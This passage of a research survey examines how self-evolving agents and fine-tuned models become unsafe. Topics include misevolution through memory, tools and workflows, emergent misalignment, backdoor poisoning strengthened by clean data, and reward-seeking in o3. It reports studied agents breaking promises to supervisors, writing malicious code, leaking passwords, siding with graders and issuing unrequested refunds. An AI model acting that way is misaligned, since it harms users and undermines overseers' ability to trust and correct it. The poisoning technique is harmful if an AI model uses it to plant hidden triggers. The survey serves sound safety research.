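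In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) gives a formal proof of this pattern. One agent has capability u₁ and another has u₂. Neither can reach a forbidden capability f alone, but together they can, because having both u₁ and u₂ makes f available. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is not new. The proof shows that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but it does not establish how often safe parts combine into an unsafe one.

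Spera also describes a partial remedy. If the developer has a complete list of what each set of capabilities makes possible, a computer can apply the list repeatedly until nothing new appears. This is fast and replaces testing every combination separately. But the dangerous combination has to be on the list, and one that causes an unforeseen harm may not be.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the problem occurred in self-evolving agents built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. They used published self-improvement methods to update the agents' memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. For each task and pair of updates, they compared the original agent, two agents with one update each, and an agent with both. They kept only the cases in which the original and both single-update agents were safe and the updates had not made the agent less useful.

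The agent with both updates behaved unsafely in 22 of 157 cases on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. The rate varied from 1.5 percent to 18 percent, although the higher figure is unreliable because it comes from only 11 cases. Zhang and colleagues also tested sets of three updates on two of the benchmarks. In 18 of 716 cases, the agent was unsafe only with all three, so testing every pair would have missed the problem.

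As an agent keeps more updates, the number of ways they can combine grows. Zhang and colleagues count the ways to combine stored items from at least two of three parts: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. With n items in each part, there are 3n² + n³ combinations. Ten items in each part give 1,300 combinations, and one more item in one part adds 120. With 100 items in each, one more adds 10,200. Zhang and colleagues check only the combinations that the agent uses during a task, just before it acts. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27 percent and required checks on 20 to 34 percent of actions.

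Software testers can also save work by covering every small combination of factors instead of every possible combination. NIST studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most software failures and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. If only pairs of changes matter, six versions are enough to test ten changes. One version is the original, and the other five contain six changes each. Every change appears in three of those five versions, so any two changes must appear together at least once. The developer can also give each change a different set of three versions, so that each change in a pair appears at least once without the other.

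This takes fewer tests than the 11 needed to try the original and each change by itself. But NIST's results come from conventional software, where a factor is usually a setting or an input value, and they may not apply to changes in a model's weights. The 18 cases that needed three updates are also a reason to test combinations larger than pairs when an agent can do serious damage.

### When a system changes its own training data

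A bank may charge a high interest rate to a borrower who seems likely to default, and the high rate then makes default more likely. If the bank trains its next model on the result, it uses data that the previous model helped to create. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely, as when hospital staff act on a warning and prevent the illness it predicted.

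In their theory, θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. Retraining finds the model that best fits the data from the previous version. A model is at a stable point if it is already the best fit for its own data, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number. The outcome would be μ if the prediction were zero, and each unit of prediction adds ε to it. The retrained model predicts the outcome that the previous version produced:

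θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

The table gives the predictions when μ is 1 and the first prediction is 0.

| Feedback strength ε | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 9.95 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 | Grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 | Grows without limit |

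When ε is between 0 and 1, the predictions settle at μ/(1 − ε), and each retraining multiplies their remaining distance from that value by ε. If ε is 1 or more and the predictions start at 0, they grow without limit. A real default rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so something outside the formula eventually stops the growth.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that in more complicated models, retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ describes how sharply the training error, which measures how badly the model fits the data, curves upwards around its minimum. β limits how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of that error. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the one-number example, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1.

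They also used 18,357 credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants could change three of their features to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but did not settle when they responded strongly.

A stable model can still be harmful. The bank's model could settle on high default predictions that its own interest rates keep making true. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. Monitoring that checks only whether predictions come true would miss the problem. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, weak feedback keeps a stable model close to the one with the lowest error, but low error does not mean that borrowers are better off.

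The 2020 theorem requires the training error to have a single bowl-shaped minimum, a condition neural networks generally do not meet. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this condition by using a different measure of how strongly the data respond to the model. Most proofs still assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). Sharp cutoffs violate this assumption. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

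Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that regularisation, a common technique that penalises large values in training, can stop strong feedback from causing runaway growth. With a penalty of strength δ, the one-number example becomes θ(t+1) = (μ + εθ(t))/(1 + δ). When feedback is positive, the predictions settle whenever ε is less than 1 + δ. With ε at 1.1, they settle at 10 under a penalty of 0.2 and at about 1.1 under a penalty of 1.

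The level therefore depends on the penalty, but the ranking of items can still be meaningful. In Hardt's example, a video platform gives videos with high predicted watch time a prominent place, so people watch them more. If this effect is equally strong for every video, retraining with a large enough penalty eventually ranks the videos by quality, even when placement influences viewing much more than quality does.

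If the strength of the feedback varies between videos, the ranking can be wrong. Without a penalty, a video of quality 1 with a feedback strength of 0.9 settles at 10, while a video of quality 2 with a feedback strength of 0.1 settles at about 2.2. The part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model can also be undesirable. For example, if users consistently rate flattering answers higher, retraining on those ratings can settle on a model that flatters users.

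Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Suppose each round uses 10 percent fresh human text and 90 percent text from the latest model. The gap between the model's text and human text then shrinks by a tenth each round, and halves in about seven rounds. If the developer instead adds the new text to a growing pool and never discards anything, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and each further halving eventually multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about a thousand. These calculations assume unlimited data and perfect training. Real training sets are finite and can leave out unusual facts and phrases, which later models then have less chance to learn.

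### What developers can still forecast

In the one-number example, a developer can work out the feedback strength from two retrainings by dividing the second change by the first. When the predictions go from 0 to 1 to 2.1, the result is 1.1/1 = 1.1, a sign of runaway growth that appears while the numbers are still small. Hardt proves a more general version of this method but points out that it can fail if conditions change over time. Suppose ε is really 0.9, but μ rises from 1 to 1.2 between the two retrainings. The predictions are still 0, 1 and 2.1, so the developer again calculates 1.1, even though this system will settle at 12 if μ stays at 1.2.

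Developers cannot observe the data that a new model will produce until they deploy it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note. A staged rollout provides some of this data early, but the feedback may be weaker in a small trial than in a full release. For example, a side street may stay clear when a navigation app sends 1 percent of drivers down it, but it jams when the app sends everyone. Developers also rarely know what people will ask next month, what share of harmful answers their scoring catches, or how changes they have never combined will interact.

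Average error rates are easier to forecast than rare harms. If 5 percent of the answers in 100,000 representative conversations contain an error, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.14 percentage points. The developer can expect a similar average next week if neither the system nor its use changes much. But a test can measure the average accurately without including a single case of a rare harm.

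Uncertainty about feedback also affects short-term forecasts less than long-term ones. In the table, the predictions for ε = 0.9 and ε = 1.1 differ by only 0.6 after three retrainings, but by more than 1,100 after 50. A developer that checks its forecast after every update can correct it before the error becomes large, if it measures the right thing.

Long-term forecasts are possible when feedback is weak. If μ is 1 and the developer knows only that ε is between 0.1 and 0.2, the long-run prediction is between 1.11 and 1.25. If ε is between 0.8 and 0.9, the developer's uncertainty about ε is just as large, but the long-run prediction is between 5 and 10. If ε is between 0.9 and 1, the prediction is at least 10 and has no upper limit.

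## Experiments with agents that learn from their own experience

An agent that stores lessons from its own work can change after every task, even if its developer never updates it. Several research groups have given such agents ordinary work, such as fixing software bugs or answering office email, and then tested whether they had become less safe. Most of the agents had, often while getting better at the work.

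### The update loop

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-evolving agent as four parts, θ = (M, mem, T, W). M is the language model, mem is the stored memory, T is the set of tools, and W is the workflow, meaning the order of the steps and, if several agents work together, which agent does what.

In task i, the agent produces a trajectory τᵢ, which is the record of what it saw and did. It then receives feedback rᵢ from a user, from its surroundings or from its own assessment. An update function f turns all this into the next version of the agent:

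θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The function f may change only one part, such as the memory. Designers choose f to maximize the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where u usually measures how well the agent did each task. If u leaves out some kind of harm, nothing in the loop discourages that harm.

In one of the test cases, a customer asks a shop's service agent about the exchange policy. The agent's memory contains earlier conversations in which refunds earned high satisfaction scores and explanations earned lower ones. The agent issues a refund that the customer never asked for. Nobody attacked this agent or gave it harmful training data. The scores measured customer satisfaction but not what it cost the shop. Shao and colleagues call such unintended changes "misevolution".

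### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues studied changes to weights by testing models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model writes programming tasks for itself, solves them and learns from whether the code works. All four models gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after this training. The researchers tested two of them every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually.

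The programming tasks contained nothing harmful. Training one model on its own correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, reduced safety even more, leaving 52.25 percent of its answers safe instead of 63.5 percent. The researchers therefore suspect that the pressure to improve at a task caused the decline. The same pressure can weaken refusals when developers fine-tune a model on harmless data. But some of the models started as base models, which have usually had little training in refusing requests, so they had less of that training to lose than a finished chatbot.

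The best-known result comes from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent worked through three rounds of real software problems and saved summaries of its strategies in memory. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 (99.4 percent) without the summaries and 87 (54.4 percent) with them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases with the summaries, the agent neither refused nor produced an answer that counted as a successful attack.

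The same kind of learning raised the agent's success rate on 50 software problems from 46 to 60 percent, so a developer who measured only success rate would have kept the memory.

The refund case comes from a second memory experiment, with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models tested did anything unsafe in these cases without memory. With memory, they acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 percent of cases on average. When one user had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing because such answers had earned high ratings before. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to get emergency care, and explained that safety mattered more than past satisfaction scores.

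The researchers wrote these histories by hand to make good ratings conflict with good service, so 71.8 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use. They also let a service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Its unsafe answers rose sharply at the next test. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but the result shows that memory can change an agent much faster than gradual retraining does.

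The researchers tested saved tools with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save the program it writes for this. It then has to unpack an archive that might contain a file path leading outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 56 to 76 percent of pairs. Sometimes the saved tool had a flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. These rates do not show that saving tools made the agents less safe, because agents that write new code each time might make the same mistakes.

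Another tool experiment did involve an attacker. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, creating 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious of the six models refused only 7.28 percent of the samples.

Finally, the researchers used software that rearranges an agent's workflow to improve its programming. After 20 rounds, the agent's score on a programming test had risen from 81.6 to 93.3 percent, but it refused 5.6 percent of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3 percent. The new workflow produced three answers and selected one, which looked harmless, but the selection step tended to favour detailed answers. In one case it passed over a program that only printed a message and chose one that communicated with an attacker's server.

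### How much the fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues also tried simple fixes. For the retrained model, they added training on 1,000 pairs of example answers. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as reference material and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers.

| Part that changed | What the test measured | Before learning | After learning | With the fix |
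|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory, coding agent | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, 40 written cases | Unsafe actions, average of the models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of these fixes restored the original level of safety. The memory instruction did little to reduce the coding agent's performance, and the agent still solved 60 percent of the 50 software problems. A warning to check outside code for danger worked better. It raised one model's refusals of malicious samples from 7.28 to 69.0 percent, but the agent still accepted almost a third of them.

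The workflow fix also required the researchers to know which step caused the problem. The selection step did not exist until the agent's workflow changed, so nobody could have written a warning about that specific step in advance. Shao and colleagues recommend that operators record every change an agent makes to itself, run safety tests before the change takes effect and keep earlier versions. For example, an operator who noticed the refunds could remove the refund habit by restoring a copy from round 50.

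### Separating memory from changing tasks

*SEABench* (2026), a later benchmark for self-evolving agents, criticises the misevolution experiments for comparing agents before and after learning without establishing that learning caused the individual failures, some of which could be due to chance. When researchers follow an agent over months of work, the work also changes, which makes it even harder to attribute failures to learning.

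Suppose an email agent mishandles one in ten sensitive messages and no others. If the share of sensitive messages rises from 5 to 20 percent, the agent's overall failure rate rises from 0.5 to 2 percent, even though the agent has not changed.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they ran agents on 1,867 real emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, dated January 2000 to August 2001. As the company neared collapse, the messages became more numerous and more sensitive. Violations, such as leaking private information or making unauthorised promises, accumulated for agents with memory, but also for an agent without it.

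To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers asked an agent the same 40 questions as its memory grew, in what they call a trigger-probe protocol. They built the memory from an initial set of messages, froze it, and asked the questions without letting the agent save anything from the test. They repeated the test after every 200 additional messages. Each time, they also put the questions to the same model with no memory.

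They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from what the agent retrieved. The share of questions that met all three conditions is q(ℓ). Because the questions and the model stay the same, a change in incoming work cannot raise q(ℓ), as it could in the mailbox comparison.

The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron mail and on two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 messages. For most designs, q(ℓ) rose as memory grew. Designs that searched widely through old messages reached about 30 to 50 percent in the invented offices. One that favoured recent messages mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at about 5 to 15 percent.

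Summaries also caused errors. In one example, an agent had handled two emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other a colleague £25,000. Its memory combined them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. Shuffling the messages changed the results for some designs but did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

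The researchers chose questions on which at least one design had failed in a trial run, so these rates do not describe ordinary office use. A random sample of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

The judge, a language model that labeled answers as safe or unsafe, is a bigger concern. The automated procedure attributed 161 violations to memory, but when a person checked 855 pairs of answers, they agreed in only 81 cases. The researchers argue that these false alarms raise the rates equally at every memory size and so cannot create a trend. Their own figures make this somewhat doubtful, because the judge wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of safe answers from agents without memory but 16.5 percent from agents with it. If having a memory makes false alarms more common, having a larger one might too. The judge made far fewer mistakes on the Enron mail, where q(ℓ) also rose.

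Another experiment in the same paper used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms whose agents work directly on a user's computer and keep their memory in text files. The researchers placed recognisable fake passwords in the computer's files and gave the agents 20 programming tasks. Before each task, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of notes about unrelated, harmless work. Software then searched the output and logs for the passwords, so the experiment did not need a judge.

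Leaks became more common with longer memories in all seven tested combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the leak rate reached 10 percent (2 of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw and 30 percent (6 of 20) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the danger. The samples are small, but a fake password in a log is much harder to dispute than a judge's opinion of an email.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor for the office agents that examines the retrieved memories before an agent answers. It caught 97 to 98 percent of the violations attributed to memory, but roughly half of its warnings were false. An operator could still have the agent answer without memory whenever the monitor raises a warning, though some answers would be less useful.

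### An early loss of safety that lasted

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents recover as they gain more experience. They tested seven models on websites and in a simulated home, keeping the models' weights fixed throughout. The agents first learned from harmless tasks. The researchers then gave them harmful instructions and measured how often the agents complied.

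Memory makes the input longer, which can itself change a model's behaviour. The researchers therefore also removed the memories and expanded the standing instructions to the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With learned experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
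| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the memories accounts for most of the increase. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents even less safe, although each memory was harmless.

When the agents kept learning during use, unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B learned from more than 800 harmless steps, and its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52 to 55 percent on a test of 657 cases. Two single tests could differ by that much by chance, but the rate stayed above its starting level in repeated tests, which is better evidence of a real increase. However, this long run used only one model.

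To find out why, three annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In many of them, the memory contained a step that is safe in some settings but dangerous in others, such as lighting something in a home. In others, it contained a general routine for finishing tasks. An agent that learns from harmless tasks sees many examples of how to act but few of when to stop.

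In the simulated home, between 18 and 39 percent of the cases had a different explanation. Without memory, the agent had failed because its answer was in the wrong format, which memory corrected. These agents had seemed safe partly because they were incompetent. Limited ability may also help explain why the small Qwen3-8B carried out only 15.6 percent of the dangerous household instructions before learning, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 30.1 percent. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in ability, which can still hurt people.

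Memory can also preserve a harmful method after the person who requested it has gone. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that turn past work into reusable skills. They cleared each conversation but kept the skills, then gave the agents harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had stored unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm reappeared in a new session. A safeguard reduced this harm by 16.0 percentage points and changed the agents' usefulness by no more than 1.3 points.

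### Simulated drift and closed societies of agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects a much larger decline, with the task success of drifting groups of agents falling from 87.3 to 50.6 percent. Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelling the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude agents instead of recording real agents at work, so the size of the decline depends on the simulation's assumptions.

The comparison is also partly circular. Rath uses an index that includes human interventions and disagreements between agents to classify agents as drifting, then reports that drifting agents have more conflicts and need more interventions. The simulation may help operators decide what to record, but they cannot use it to predict how quickly a real agent will deteriorate. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite Rath in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, which proposes a design for safer memory,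 when they warn that agents may reinforce poor workflows.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make the even stronger claim that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain cut off from outside information and stay safe at the same time. Their argument starts from a sound theorem that the system's information about human safety standards cannot increase if no outside information enters. But that information could stay the same if, for example, the system kept a fixed copy of its original safety filter and applied it to all new training data.

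Wang and colleagues need more assumptions to conclude that safety declines. They consider a stage at which some safe behaviours have already become rare, and assume that behaviours missing from the training data become rarer still. Such losses are plausible because a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The danger is real for systems that train only on their own output, but the argument does not prove that every isolated system becomes unsafe.

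The practical evidence is weak. Wang and colleagues describe posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents invented a lobster religion and others joined in. These are selected anecdotes, and the researchers did not measure how the agents changed over time. They also ran 20 rounds of self-improvement with Qwen3-8B and attacked the model after each round. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of its answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers were already quite harmful at the start, and the result may not hold for larger models.

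Relatively little research exists on how agents fail over long periods. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed work on agents that carry out long tasks. Of the 1,419 papers in their first collection, only 10 dealt mainly with theories of failure, reliability or the oversight of long-running agents. A targeted search then added 128 papers, mostly on theory and safety, so the count of 10 partly reflects where they had first looked.

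### Stronger models, longer use and learned refusals

A stronger model can reduce these problems, but not reliably. In one run of the 40 written cases from Shao and colleagues, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, although both were among the leading models of 2025. In the password experiment, leaks increased least with Claude Opus 4.6 and most with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while the results for GPT-5.4 depended heavily on the platform. The coding agent whose refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points had refused nearly everything at first, so good behaviour before learning is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

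OpenAI's GPT-6 models are newer than any of these models. They may use memory more carefully, but they can also carry out more of the actions that a bad memory might lead them to try. A developer would have to repeat the tests with each new model, using the same memory system and tools that customers have.

The experiments are also short compared with real use. The coding agent learned for three rounds, the refund agent learned for 100, and the password experiment stopped at 20,000 tokens of notes, or roughly 15,000 words. An office assistant could accumulate more than that in a few weeks. The early decline that Zhao and colleagues found suggests that even short tests are worth running, but nobody can predict from them how five years of memories would affect an agent.

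Most of the tests also check for known harms, such as malicious code or leaked passwords. They can still reveal an unexpected cause, such as the workflow that favored more detailed answers. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every form misevolution could take.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents a mix of harmless and harmful tasks and controlled which memories they kept. Memories of carrying out harmful requests made the agents less safe, but memories of refusing them largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the agents had both kinds of memory. The agents with refusals in memory also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started refusing those too.

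## Experiments in which a small training change has wide effects

Agents that learn from their own work can pick up habits that nobody chose. In several experiments since 2025, fine-tuned models have also shown behaviour that nothing in their training data seemed to teach, even though developers choose that data and can read every example beforehand.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied a program with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions, it called for AI to enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or was malicious in some other way. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers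 use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers explained how the team varied the training data to find out what mattered. Secure code caused no misalignment. Insecure code caused almost none if the user had asked for it and given a reason, so the effect of similarly flawed code can depend on the request before it. The insecure-code model also mostly refused harmful requests, unlike a jailbroken model, which people have altered or tricked into complying, so a developer that tested only for refusals might have released it.

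Researchers surveyed experts before publication, and the experts failed to predict the result, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

The size of the effect varies a lot. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it with new datasets in three families of models, including models as small as 0.5 billion weights. But a critic commenting on the LessWrong post about the paper pointed out that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, gave misaligned answers only 4 to 6 percent of the time after training on insecure code. The critic also objected that the highest rates in the original study came from questions the researchers had picked by hand or made to resemble the training data. Later experiments with other data have reached much higher rates, so the effect is not just a product of those questions. Still, 20 percent is not a typical rate for fine-tuning.

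### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model can fit the insecure-code data by learning a narrow rule, such as adding flaws to programs, or a general one, such as acting maliciously. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow rule, but the general one is more stable and efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned on other subjects.

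Another explanation is that the model adopts a character it learned from its pre-training text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that found "misaligned persona" features, patterns of activity inside the model that resemble a malicious character. The strength of these patterns predicts how misaligned the model will be, and changing them changes its behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, since adopting a character the model has already learned may be an efficient way to fit the new data.

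A developer can't use either explanation to identify which examples are dangerous, and two batches of the same size and type can carry very different risks. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5 percent of the bad data produced up to 60 percent misaligned answers, while training on another selected 5 percent produced only 20 percent.

Several training methods reduce the effect. Developers can penalise the model for moving far from its original answers, mix in safe examples, or fine-tune it again on harmless data. They can also use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The model then tends to connect the behaviour with that instruction, which developers leave out when the model is in use. The method resembles the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code.

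*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that harmless data, further fine-tuning and inoculation prompting can leave a model conditionally misaligned, meaning that it behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that resemble its training. A developer that repeats its usual tests after applying one of these methods may wrongly conclude that the misalignment is gone.

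### Clean data that strengthens a hidden effect

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on 5,000 of these "poisoned" lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, a copy trained on both sets answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise.

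More training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent. (That a list of numbers can carry a preference for German at all is an earlier discovery, called subliminal learning. It requires both models to start from the same weights.)

The researchers' explanation is that in the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so training can link German to either one. It mostly links German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simplified formula gives the share L of the trait that the new model shows when it sees the name:

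L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the name (c). The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

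| Clean examples added | L if the task is the same (q = 1) | L if the task is unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a hypothesis. It reproduces the general shape of the results, but it cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

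A second experiment is closer to what developers do. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. They then replaced 80 percent of the examples with the model's own clean answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Although only 194 bad examples remained, the rate under the inoculation prompt more than doubled, to 15.7 percent. The rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5 percent, so a routine test without the inoculation prompt would miss the increase.

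These results show a limit of data screening. A developer might fine-tune a trial model on a suspicious batch, see no harm and approve it, but then find that harm appears when they mix the batch with similar clean data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

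Testing the full mixture is safer, but the tester still has to include the trigger in the prompts, and someone who doesn't suspect the name Michael has no reason to compare it with other names. Removing the trigger from the data depends less on luck. When Clarke and colleagues deleted all the names, German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they checked. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources could remove or standardise the templates and tags that distinguish each source, though they have not tested this.

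### Models that side with the grader

Reading the data reveals even less about reinforcement learning, because two models can earn the same scores for different reasons. One may write honest reports because its developer wants honesty, and the other because the grader, the automated procedure that scores its outputs, has rewarded honest reports. They behave alike until the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second model's tendency reward-seeking.

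To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other copy's documents, the two swap preferences. The two styles work equally well, so if each copy tends to follow the grader, the model probably gives the grader's wishes more weight than the leadership's.

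The researchers first checked the method on models that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents instead set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less between versions.

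Another test measured honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then giving it a programming task that tempted it to break the promise. A late version of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's rate was already close to 87 percent before it was trained on any of the documents, so the large change came from the documents about rewarding honesty. A developer could see such a model keep its promises in a test without learning that this depended on what the model expected the grader to reward.

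These versions of o3 came from a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so they were not the ones the public used. The trend was clear in two of the main coding tests but mixed in two others, and the researchers do not know why. They checked possible explanations for the change, including that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, and found none that could account for it.

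The result may also not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This does not refute the original finding, because Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, but developers cannot assume that every reinforcement learning run makes a model more reward-seeking.

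The behaviour that a training run rewards seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 to 15 points.

### Which traits spread during training

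Researchers have begun to replace such case-by-case findings with general theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduced a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

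Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of practice. If all of them use the same environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 environments, each local trick has 100 chances, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards still has 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model, in which even a tendency that is very rare at first comes to dominate if the training is varied enough. This is a problem for developers, who often vary training to keep a model from relying on local tricks.

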